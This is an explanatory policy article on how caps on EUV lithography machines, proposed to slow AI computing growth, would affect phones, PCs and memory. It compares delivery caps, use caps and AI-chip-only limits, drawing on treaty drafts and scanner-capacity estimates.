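# How a cap on EUV lithography would affect phones, memory and other non-AI chips

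## What EUV machines make and what a cap would limit

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the circuits of computer chips with light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Chipmakers use them for the processors in phones and PCs, much of the newest memory, and AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres. Some people who want to slow the growth of AI computing power have therefore proposed capping how many of these machines ASML may deliver, or how much their owners may use them. Such a cap would also affect phones, PCs and memory, which nobody means to restrict. The size of that effect depends first on what the machines do, which products need them and how many machines there are.

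### How a scanner prints a chip

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for many copies of the same design. The factory, or fab, builds the circuit one layer at a time. For each layer, it deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and shines a pattern onto it. Then it develops the resist like a photograph and etches away the material left bare. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, going from blank wafer to finished chips can take six months.

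The pattern comes from a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the design of one layer of one chip. In older machines, light passes through the mask. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine, or scanner, works in a vacuum, steers the light with mirrors, and uses reflective masks. Lasers produce the light by striking 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

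The scanner moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while the image sweeps across a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. It then shifts the wafer to the next field and repeats the sweep, dozens of times, until patterns cover the whole wafer. An exposure is one such pass over a whole wafer for one layer.

A finished chip needs a great many of them. ASML puts the number of printing rounds for an entire chip at 100 or more. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview of March 2026, counted about 70 masks for a wafer at the 3-nanometre node, 20 of them for EUV. (A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as N5 or N3 at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The number in its name no longer measures anything on the chip.)

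The other 50 or so layers do without EUV because their details are coarser. The smallest detail that a scanner can print follows a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the width of the smallest printable detail, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather light. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use wavelengths of 193 nanometres and more, still print most chip layers. Fabs reserve EUV for the layers with the finest patterns. ASML's newest EUV models, called High NA, raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest printable detail 40% narrower at the same k₁.

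DUV can replace EUV up to a point. Where EUV often needs a single exposure, a fab can split a dense layer over several masks and print it in several DUV exposures, a method called multiple patterning. This takes more steps and more masks, and usually produces more faulty chips. Chinese chipmakers, an example raised in the interview with Patel, make 7-nanometre chips this way. So whether a layer needs EUV depends partly on cost.

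Wafer counts are a poor measure of how much EUV a product uses, because the number of EUV layers differs so much from one chip to another. Patel calculated that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built from Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator at the time, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The 3-nanometre wafers are less than a quarter of that total, but at 20 EUV exposures each they take 1.1 million exposures, more than half of the roughly 2 million that Patel counted for the whole gigawatt. The other 176,000 wafers share the remaining 0.9 million, or about five exposures each. On those figures, the EUV time for one wafer of 3-nanometre processors would be enough for four wafers of memory.

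Exposures are a better unit, but an imperfect one, because some layers need a higher dose of light than others and so keep the wafer in the scanner longer.

### Which products depend on EUV

The first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. VerWey lists products that contained them by 2024, including the most advanced AI chips, smartphones, high-performance computers and autonomous driving systems. When the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering surveyed the field, only five companies used EUV in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A sixth, Japan's Rapidus, planned to join them in 2027.

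Phone processors, PC processors and accelerators all have a very high number of transistors, which makes EUV worth its price. The first processor in volume production with High NA EUV is a PC chip, Intel's Panther Lake, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses the new machines to print certain layers of some Panther Lake processors.

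A cap could affect recent DRAM of every kind, including the memory in ordinary laptops, although a DRAM wafer needs far fewer EUV exposures than a processor wafer. In an article about HBM, the stacked DRAM that goes beside AI accelerators, Semiconductor Engineering reported that DRAM makers used EUV selectively and that DUV was still dominant in the core layers, where the data are stored. EUV use has grown since then. ASML reports that DRAM makers adopted more of it in 2025 because the cost per exposure had fallen.

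Chipmakers still use the older machines to make flash memory, which stores photos and files when the power is off. They also use them for most of the world's simple chips, such as sensors, power electronics and the small controllers that run a car's windows or a factory's motors. ASML introduced one older model, the PAS 5500, in the early 1990s. Nearly all PAS 5500s are still running, and ASML credits them with around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones.

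A cap on EUV would not affect those components, but it would still affect phone makers because it would cover the processor and main memory that every phone needs. Cars are less exposed, since most of their chips come from mature processes. The cap would affect their computers for automated driving and any recent DRAM they carry.

A cap could directly affect only chips with at least one EUV layer, but it could affect other chips indirectly. If fabs responded to an EUV shortage with multiple patterning, they would need more time on the most advanced DUV machines, which are also used to make other chips. Makers of simple car chips would probably notice little of this, because they still mostly use older equipment.

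### How many machines there are

Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had "something like 250 to 300" EUV scanners. That figure seems rough, but annual additions are better documented. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, lists sales of 44 EUV systems in 2024 and 48 in 2025, including four High NA machines in 2025.

Output is rising quickly. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put that year's capacity for standard, lower-aperture EUV machines at around 65. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Patel had expected 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, so the 2028 increase would take ASML past his end-of-decade figure about two years early.

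Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected its planned supply for both years to fall short of demand, and was studying an increase for 2028 beyond the second 30%. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. A cap set above demand would change nothing, but with demand ahead of supply, any cap below ASML's planned output would limit sales from the first day.

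The number of exposures an EUV fleet can make in a year is the number of scanners, times the wafers each handles in an hour, times the hours each runs in a year. Patel assumed 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime. On those assumptions, one scanner makes about 590,000 exposures a year, and a fleet of 250 to 300 makes roughly 150 to 180 million, only some of which are used for AI chips.

The hourly rate is the least certain of these inputs. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, nearly three times Patel's number. Older machines and layers that need a high dose of light probably explain some of the gap, and Patel said he left out throughput improvements for simplicity. If the true average were 150 wafers an hour, the fleet's capacity would be double the figure above.

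### Limits on deliveries, on use and on products

A delivery cap limits how many new scanners ASML may ship. Existing machines can keep running, and about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A cap therefore does not reduce chip output on the day it begins, but it limits growth, so fabs make fewer chips in later years than they otherwise would have.

A use cap limits how many exposures EUV scanners, including those already installed, may make. A mild cap can freeze exposures at the present level, while a stricter one can cut production within weeks.

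The table compares the two for rules that start in January 2027. The fleet numbers are the sum of Patel's figure of 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026 and ASML's planned output of standard machines, including the 2028 increase that ASML was still studying in July. They exclude High NA machines, with no subtraction for retired machines.

| Rule from January 2027 | EUV scanners at the end of 2028 | Immediate effect on output |
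| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 510–560 | None |
| Deliveries held at 65 a year | 445–495 | None |
| No deliveries at all | 315–365 | None |
| Use held to 80% of present exposures | No limit on number | A fifth of EUV exposures lost |

After two years, holding deliveries at the 2026 rate would thus leave the fleet about an eighth smaller than planned, and halting them would leave it more than a third smaller. The use cap in the last row would apply to the 315 to 365 scanners installed at the start of 2027. At Patel's rates, it would remove some 37 to 43 million exposures a year, roughly the number needed to make 2 million wafers at the 3-nanometre node, and fabs would have to decide immediately which customers' chips to cut.

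The delivery rows overstate how much such a cap would restrict EUV capacity, because fabs can get more out of the scanners they have. ASML sells upgrades that turn older systems into improved models, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that these were adding significant wafer capacity for customers. The NXE:3800E handles 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it regards as a step towards even faster machines. A delivery cap that didn't cover upgrades would let total exposures keep rising for years even if no new scanners were installed.

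Both kinds of cap are tool-level caps, which restrict machines or their total use regardless of what they print. Under these caps, a phone processor and an AI accelerator with the same number of EUV layers count the same. A product-level cap instead restricts a defined class of chips, such as AI accelerators above a certain performance, without restricting the scanners. It spares phones and PCs by design, but someone has to define the class and check what leaves the fabs. A middle option is a tool-level cap with a carve-out that exempts chips not meant for AI or reserves some capacity for them. The carve-out also requires someone to distinguish these chips from AI chips.

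As of December 2026, there is no global cap on EUV deliveries or use. The closest restriction is the Dutch government's refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to Chinese firms. This limits where the machines can go but not how many ASML can build, and because orders exceed supply, other buyers are waiting for any machine that cannot go to China.

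## The case for limiting the machines

People who want to limit EUV scanners usually reach that position by ruling out other options. The columnist Matthew Yglesias reasoned this way early on, in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). He wrote that the founders of some AI labs believed their own line of research could well end in an AI takeover or human extinction, yet the labs skipped precautions as basic as keeping their systems off the internet. Precautions slow a lab down, so a lab that takes them could lose the race to one that doesn't.

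Governments usually deal with this kind of problem by binding all the competitors to one rule, but an American rule would not bind Chinese labs, and China has its own chip designers and fabs. Yglesias saw ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, the result of 17 years and $9 billion of development, as a way around this limit. He wrote that fabs used the machines for all modern chips, so a rule on ASML could affect labs that no single government can regulate.

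The newest phones also need EUV, so a government that controls the machines has as much power over phone makers as over AI labs. Someone who still wants to limit the machines can either accept the damage to other chips or try to design the limit to spare them.

### Few machines and one maker

Limiting the machines is appealing because scanners are much easier to track than chips. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, reports that OpenAI trained its 2023 model GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips. That is 80 to 100 times the number of EUV scanners in the world, by Patel's estimate.

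Scanners are also hard to hide. Each is roughly the size of a bus and costs more than $200 million, according to *The Geography of Compute*. Casteels (2026) reports in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed one EUV machine might have reached China. ASML rejected the claim, saying that it can account for every installed EUV machine through remote telemetry. Governments can therefore disagree even about a few hundred machines, but this dispute was over a single scanner, and no government could hope to notice a single missing accelerator.

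PauseAI calls ASML a fundamental choke point and says its EUV machines have remote kill-switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The group argues that, in some ways, a pause button therefore already exists. But switching off a scanner stops production of phone processors as well as AI accelerators. PauseAI's advice to governments is about AI chips. It recommends writing firmware that lets an authority license their use, making chip designers adopt it, setting up the licensing body, finding out where existing chips are, and investing in tamper-proof hardware. None of these steps limits scanners, so the guide supports the claim that ASML is a choke point more than it supports a cap on ASML's machines.

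In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues that governments could enforce a treaty because one company builds the lithography machines and another, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. But his treaty would prohibit superintelligence itself, and he doesn't ask for a limit on the machines.

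A cap on EUV scanners could restrict the processors in new phones while leaving some AI chips unaffected. PauseAI notes that Groq, a designer of AI chips, has used a 14-nanometre process, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes 7-nanometre AI chips without EUV.

Because only one company makes EUV scanners, a cap would also need the agreement of only a few governments. A forum post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, argues that the European Union could halt exports of ASML's scanners and the German optics inside them. Casteels gives reasons to doubt this. Export control is a national power under EU law, and the Netherlands has restricted ASML only under American pressure. ASML builds the light source for every EUV machine in San Diego, and the US claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. A lasting cap would probably need the consent of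 both the Dutch and US governments, and Apple as well as Nvidia would lobby the US government about it.

### Accepting the cost to other chips

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, would go well beyond a cap. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post that announced his campaign organisation Evitable, he proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, two 2026 interviews with Henri Mattila, he again called for getting rid of recent chips, along with giant AI data centres and advanced manufacturing techniques, which, taken literally, include EUV.

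His main reason is the size of the risk. He thinks the end of humanity is more likely than not on the present course. He also thinks that, even with an infinite budget, researchers have no plan they could carry out in any known amount of time to control much smarter systems. Anyone who believes this can accept a great deal of damage to the phone market. The argument won't persuade people who don't share his estimate. Mattila, for example, thinks those who would restrict basic freedoms must first make the case for the danger, and he has yet to see how the catastrophe would happen.

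Another of Krueger's arguments depends less on the odds of extinction. He expects an open-source version of any dangerous model to appear within roughly a year of a lab building it. To control such models, governments would then have to monitor what people do on their own computers, which he considers dangerous in itself and likely to fail. If labs lacked the hardware to build the models, this monitoring would be unnecessary. By this argument, a cap would make laptops improve slowly or cost more, but it would spare their owners government monitoring.

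That trade is available only if the limit on machines comes early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a plan in which governments act at the last minute and begin to monitor computing power after an emergency. Consumer computers would "hopefully" be exempt under this plan, unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI had come to need very little computing power. If the limit came that late, consumers might lose both the hardware and the privacy.

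The same paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, outlines a Chip Production Moratorium, under which the world would pause production of new AI hardware. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They reason that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that a halt in production might delay it by decades even if nobody governed the chips already in use. They add that this depends on how soon production stops. Most of the two years in the tenfold forecast have now passed.

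The tools listed in the paper include restricting access to EUV machines and shutting down fabs. Other countries could confirm a shutdown from satellite images or electricity use. The moratorium requires only that nobody makes new cutting-edge chips, and according to the paper, rival states could easily verify this for themselves.

Phone and PC processors are cutting-edge chips too, and the description of the moratorium makes no exception for them. An exception would weaken the plan's main advantage, which is that it is easy to verify. In a satellite image, a fab that makes phone processors looks like a fab that makes accelerators. A rival can see that a fab has stopped, but not that it has stopped making accelerators while still making phone processors.

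### Slower improvement and fewer phones

Krueger doesn't think people would miss much. He told Mattila that consumer electronics would remain, that they had "not improved that much" anyway, and that only AI computers would go. He offered no figures, and he conflates two largely unrelated losses. A limit on machines can slow the improvement of phones, and it can reduce the number of phones companies can make.

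There is a reasonable case that phone buyers could manage with less improvement. Every phone sold before 2019 did without EUV-made chips, and those phones already handled maps, video calls and banking. A buyer whose next phone is no faster than the last loses something, perhaps longer battery life or a better camera, but many people would hardly notice.

Even if phones stopped improving, people would still need new processors and memory, because phones break and wear out. If governments took EUV away altogether, chipmakers would have to print processors on the older DUV machines in the quantities that people buy today. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips this way, but PauseAI describes its production as plagued by low yields, meaning that many of the chips are faulty. Other chipmakers would also have to redesign current processors for an older process and find room on machines already in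 use. For some years, there would probably be fewer phones, at higher prices.

Krueger's proposal also leaves unclear whether TSMC would keep making phone processors. If its advanced fabs closed, the newest phones and laptops would lose their main supplier of processors. If the fabs stayed open for phone chips, someone would have to make sure they made nothing else.

A delivery cap is much milder, because the existing scanners keep running. A rough calculation suggests that they are enough for phones. At Patel's rates, one scanner's 590,000 exposures a year are enough for 29,500 wafers at the 3-nanometre node. If a phone processor measures 100 square millimetres and four in five processors work, each wafer holds about 500 good ones, and one scanner can supply about 15 million phones a year. If the world buys 1.2 billion phones a year, putting such a processor in every one would take about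 80 scanners, between a quarter and a third of the fleet that Patel estimated.

This estimate assumes round numbers for sizes, yields and sales, and it leaves out the phones' memory. But it overstates the EUV capacity needed for processors, since many cheaper phones use chips with fewer EUV layers or none.

So a freeze on deliveries needn't make phones scarce. They would become scarce if AI companies outbid phone makers for the scanner time that phone processors now use, which seems plausible given the shortage of 2026. The effect also depends heavily on whether the cap covers servicing. According to the forum post about the EU, an export ban would halt chip production over time, because the machines need some maintenance and spare parts from ASML. But the machines can last for decades, so a cap that let servicing continue would leave phone makers with roughly today's capacity for many years.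 A ban on spare parts would eventually stop production of both phone processors and AI accelerators.

### Limiting the machines while protecting other chips

Krueger wants AI chips to disappear and consumer electronics to survive. As long as any EUV scanners keep running, achieving both requires a rule about which chips they are used to make. The positions above suggest another design, which would keep the limit on machines but protect chips that are not meant for AI. Nobody seems to have published a defense of it.

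Governments could exempt certain chips from the limit, reserve scanner time for them, or count exposures by product (perhaps by mask) and limit only those for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they froze EUV use at 160 million exposures a year and reserved 100 million for phones, PCs and ordinary memory. At Patel's figure of about 2 million exposures per gigawatt, the other 60 million would be enough for 30 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year. To reduce that to 10 gigawatts, governments could cut the AI share to 20 million and keep the reserve at 100 million. With a plain cap, they would have to cut the total and hope that AI companies, rather than phone makers, reduced their use.

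The existing proposals closest to a cap put conditions on the buyers of scanners and exempt no products. At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI (2025) demanded that ASML supply only customers who make a binding commitment to a moratorium on superintelligence. These customers would also have to accept checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own business customers. PauseAI argues this would preserve useful AI, such as AI for medical research and climate modelling.

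Under such a rule, TSMC could buy as many scanners as ASML would sell it if it signed. Apple could presumably sign easily too. Nvidia would have to bind the AI labs and cloud companies that buy its accelerators, which is much harder. If TSMC refused to sign because it didn't want to lose Nvidia, it would get no new scanners for Apple's chips either. The rule would also give up much of the advantage of regulating machines, since the commission would have to check companies all along the supply chain instead of a few hundred scanners.

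Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a narrower proposal in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. They would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, a chip venture planned by Elon Musk. Paul van Gerven (2026), who summarises their proposal in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, shares their concern but thinks that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

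This proposal would barely affect phones and would do little to limit AI computing power, because if Musk were refused a machine, ASML could sell it to the next chipmaker in the queue, which would be free to make accelerators with it.

An effective cap that protected other chips would need inspectors inside the fabs. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to verifiably shutting fabs down, but they expect both restricting equipment and inspecting fabs to take significant effort. Inspectors might check, for example, that a fab makes only authorised designs or no more than a set number of chips. PauseAI considers fab inspections feasible but expensive, and notes that they need the host country's consent. A country might well refuse to let foreign inspectors examine its most valuable industrial secrets, even if it would allow satellites to photograph its fabs.

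Even so, inspectors would have a manageable number of places to visit. Only a handful of companies use EUV in volume production, and Barnett and colleagues put the number of highly advanced fabs in the dozens. Inspectors would not have to follow chips to data centres around the world, as long as they could tell in the fab what each wafer was for. That is fairly easy for a phone processor, but harder for memory that could go into either a laptop or an AI server.

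## The case for limiting AI chips instead, and the case against any limit

If inspectors have to enter the fabs anyway to tell a phone wafer from an AI wafer, governments could limit AI chips instead of the scanners. The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest AI training runs and monitor the chips capable of them.

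Scher, Abecassis and their colleague Peter Barnett had also written the paper that outlined the Chip Production Moratorium, but the treaty would let chip production continue. They acknowledge that with chips and fabs intact, a state that later broke the agreement could move much faster than if countries had dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them. After dismantling, it might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. They accept that risk to keep existing AI in use and make the plan easier to agree on.

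### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the draft, an inspection agency would coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or could make them. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. TSMC's fabs for phone processors could presumably make accelerators too, so inspectors would probably need to enter them.

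Where the agency can't track AI chips, their production must stop until it can. The agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft gives no figure, but the limit should allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, while preventing any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and developing superintelligence before others could react.

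A limit on AI chips could help phone makers. Unlike an EUV cap, which would reduce the manufacturing capacity that everyone shares, it would leave that capacity in place and reduce the competition for it. The 55,000 3-nanometre wafers needed for Patel's gigawatt of AI data centres could instead supply processors for about 27 million phones.

But Article VI also restricts the scanners. Sales of AI chips between member countries have a presumption of approval, while sales of equipment for making those chips, including lithography machines, need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule on the grounds that an accelerator is useful for a few years, but a fab can produce accelerators for many. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

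Members could freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips, but the same EUV scanner can print both those and AI chips. If the rules classed every EUV scanner as AI equipment, either the American or the Chinese government could block any delivery, even one to a fab that made only phone processors. The treaty would then act as a cap on deliveries, though with no fixed number. If the rules went by the buyer's purpose instead, someone would have to keep checking that the purpose hadn't changed. The draft leaves both the complete list of equipment and the precise definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

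Countries outside the agreement would face a more direct restriction. Members could sell them ordinary advanced chips only with the agency's authorisation, and the draft defines advanced chips as those made at the 28-nanometre node or a newer one. That includes phone processors and many chips that don't need EUV, so the treaty could affect more products in those countries than an EUV cap would.

### How small the side effects would be

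Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring of AI chip production to have "relatively small spillover effects". They write that some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, but that the two kinds of chip are easy to tell apart. Today's AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument and says there would be few spillovers. Nvidia's H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre. Chips like it typically run AI tens to thousands of times faster than the processors in ordinary computers. The supplement also argues that AI must account for the vast majority of these chips' use, because Nvidia's revenue grew so much during the AI boom.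 It concludes that preventing the chips' manufacture "need not have much effect on consumer hardware".

The revenue argument makes a convincing case that few people outside AI would miss the accelerators, apart from some who use them for physics or weather simulations. But it leaves open whether inspectors could stop a fab from making accelerators without disrupting its phone chip production, since both kinds of chip begin as patterned wafers, often in the same fab.

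Scher and colleagues are less confident about that. They compare chip fabs with the missile plants covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, where inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving the site. They admit that chips are harder to inspect because their function and capabilities are difficult to discern from the outside.

This is compatible with the claim that AI chips are easy to identify, but only if inspectors can inspect closely. HBM is a good sign of an AI chip once a packaging plant has mounted it beside the processor. A processor wafer in the fab has no HBM yet, so an inspector there would have to examine the design or the masks. Apple would lose some secrecy and might face some delay, which is much milder than a shortage of processors.

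The rule on halting production causes more trouble. Suppose a country refuses to admit inspectors to a fab that makes both accelerators and phone processors. Article VI would stop only the accelerators, but other countries couldn't confirm from outside that production of them had stopped, and might well demand that the whole fab close. The draft's fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, has the same weakness because, as Scher and colleagues note, it would still require some monitoring to make sure that fabs were producing only other chips or had shut down.

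Inspectors would also need a definition of an AI chip. The draft describes it as a chip designed primarily for AI computations, and its examples include neural processing units, which most new phone processors contain. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. For data centres, they avoid this problem by regulating any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, far more than almost any consumer owns. Inspectors in a fab would have no such group to measure, so Article VI depends on a definition of the single chip.

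### Controls on fabs and their equipment

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production. Only two, from Scher and colleagues and from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, include either a cap on chip production or export controls on fab equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control new AI chips with today's supply chain. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Packaging looks like an especially good place for a limit because phone processors use a different kind.

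Under their controls on fabs, governments would halt production at any fab they couldn't track and would normally block chipmaking equipment from going to anyone outside the agreement. Taken literally, the halt is broader than the one in Article VI and would stop phone chips too. But the paper deals only with AI accelerators, so the halt may be meant to cover only those.

These controls would weaken if dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Nobody can build a fab for frontier AI chips in secret today, because it would be too large and complex. If fewer or simpler chips were enough, a smaller fab could make them, and a government might be able to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden fabs do, since even a small fab is easier to find than a data centre. Still, they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside the chips.

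Tracking scanners is much less restrictive than capping them. A company that makes phone processors could buy as many as ASML would sell it, provided inspectors knew where each one was.

The case for capping scanners is strongest where chip tracking might fail. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and the rest include hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, with no known owner. Monitoring at the fab could keep new chips from disappearing in the same way, but a lapse of a few months could let many through. A cap on scanners would restrict the supply of new AI chips even if nobody tracked them.

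Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that governments could control AI chips, but they assess only technical feasibility. They leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, as well as legal and commercial obstacles, so their work is little help in judging how much the controls would burden everyone else.

### Building more machines instead

Chipmakers are asking ASML for more scanners, and ASML wants to supply them. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that Fouquet said in October, "we have to do more". ASML has an obvious interest in selling more scanners. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly profit had risen from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year.

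Fouquet was talking about orders, not taking a position on a global cap, but his remarks suggest an alternative to one. If AI companies and phone makers are competing for too little capacity, more scanners could ease the shortage without any government having to decide which chips deserve priority. A cap would prevent the shortage from easing this way.

At Patel's rates, the 20 or so extra machines planned for 2027 could make about 12 million exposures a year, enough for the processors in roughly 300 million phones or for 6 gigawatts of AI data centres. Phone buyers would gain a lot if most of the extra machines printed phone chips, but little if AI companies bought nearly all of the output. People like Krueger, who want less AI computing power, would see another 6 gigawatts a year as the problem.

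### Objections to limits on sales to China

Most public opposition to limits on ASML concerns a different policy, a US bill about China called the MATCH Act. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in April 2026. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China, so the bill would mainly affect its sale and maintenance of older DUV machines there.

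The Dutch government objects to the bill. In May, Hoogeveen, a member of parliament, asked the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, what it would mean for ASML (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). Sjoerdsma replied in writing that each country is responsible for its own export laws. He described the Dutch approach as surgical, saying that it applies the same rules to all countries, considers each licence application on its merits, and is not an export ban. In June, he warned that broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position, and that the industry's supply chains are sensitive to disruption (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

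Criticism of the bill sharpened in the autumn, as its chances of passing improved. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) attributes the improvement to a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and expects Congress to include the bill in its annual defence legislation. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that Sjoerdsma told Dutch MPs in late November that the restrictions went "far, far too far". By early December the Dutch parliament had written to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was seeking European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

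The Netherlands might still accept a global cap, because its main complaint, that one country would be imposing its law on another, would not apply to a treaty it had signed. Other parts of the Dutch position fit badly with a cap, however. Under a limit of 65 machines a year, the government would have to refuse the 66th even if it had no reason to distrust the buyer, which is hard to reconcile with judging each application on its merits.

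ASML's response to controls on China is an even weaker guide to the effects of a global cap. When the United States tightened its rules in December 2024, ASML (2024) did not expect its long-term demand scenarios to change, because it based them on global wafer demand and not on where fabs are. If a Chinese company can't buy a machine, a fab elsewhere may need one instead. Under a global cap, ASML could not make up the lost sale elsewhere.

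ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. His argument could extend to a global cap, which would give chipmakers everywhere a reason to support a competitor to ASML, unless the cap covered EUV machines from any manufacturer.

Trade associations have objected to both kinds of control, though in other contexts. SEMI (2023), which represents the electronics manufacturing supply chain, warned of the risks of "unilateral and broad controls" in response to new US export controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes another US bill, which would require advanced chips to verify their location before export. The Next Web quotes its warning about "untested and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Governments that tracked chips instead of capping machines could therefore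 still face industry opposition.

No large phone or PC maker appears to have taken a public position on an EUV cap, probably because no government is close to adopting one. Their interests are also mixed, since a plain cap could leave them short of processors and memory, while a limit on AI chips alone might make both cheaper.

### What the disagreement turns on

People who would cap scanners and accept the damage, cap them but protect other chips, limit only AI chips, or build more machines disagree partly about how dangerous AI is. Facts about lithography won't settle that. But they also depend on different answers to several factual questions:

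- How much of the world's EUV capacity do AI chips use? The smaller their share, the more of any overall cut would have to come from other products, unless those had protection.
- Who loses when capacity is short? Phone buyers have more to fear from a cap if AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers and memory.
- Can inspectors separate memory for AI from ordinary memory? Article VI assumes that they can at least monitor HBM, and a carve-out would need to protect the DRAM in laptops and phones.
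- Can fabs report EUV use product by product, in a form that a rival government would believe? A use cap that spared phone processors would depend on this.
- Could gaming graphics chips and other consumer hardware replace accelerators? If so, a limit on AI chips would either miss a good deal of computing power or have to cover consumer products as well.
- How would ASML respond to a cap? If it invested less in new machines, phones and PCs could feel the effects long after the cap ended.
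- How precise can a rule be before cheating defeats it? A scanner count is easy to check, but it can't distinguish a phone from a data centre.

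## How much EUV capacity AI chips use

AI chips probably account for about two-fifths of the world's EUV exposures in 2026, though the true share could be as low as a quarter or more than half. This is a calculation from other people's figures, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of EUV use by product. The published estimates count wafers instead. One is that AI took about a tenth of the world's most advanced logic wafers (used for processors and similar chips, not memory) in 2025, and another is that it is taking more than half of one important type in 2026. These estimates can both be right because they cover different years, nodes and chips.

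### A tenth of the logic and nine-tenths of the HBM

Epoch AI estimated that accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's logic wafers made at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025, but over 90% of its HBM and a similar share of its CoWoS capacity. CoWoS is the TSMC process that packages a processor together with its HBM.

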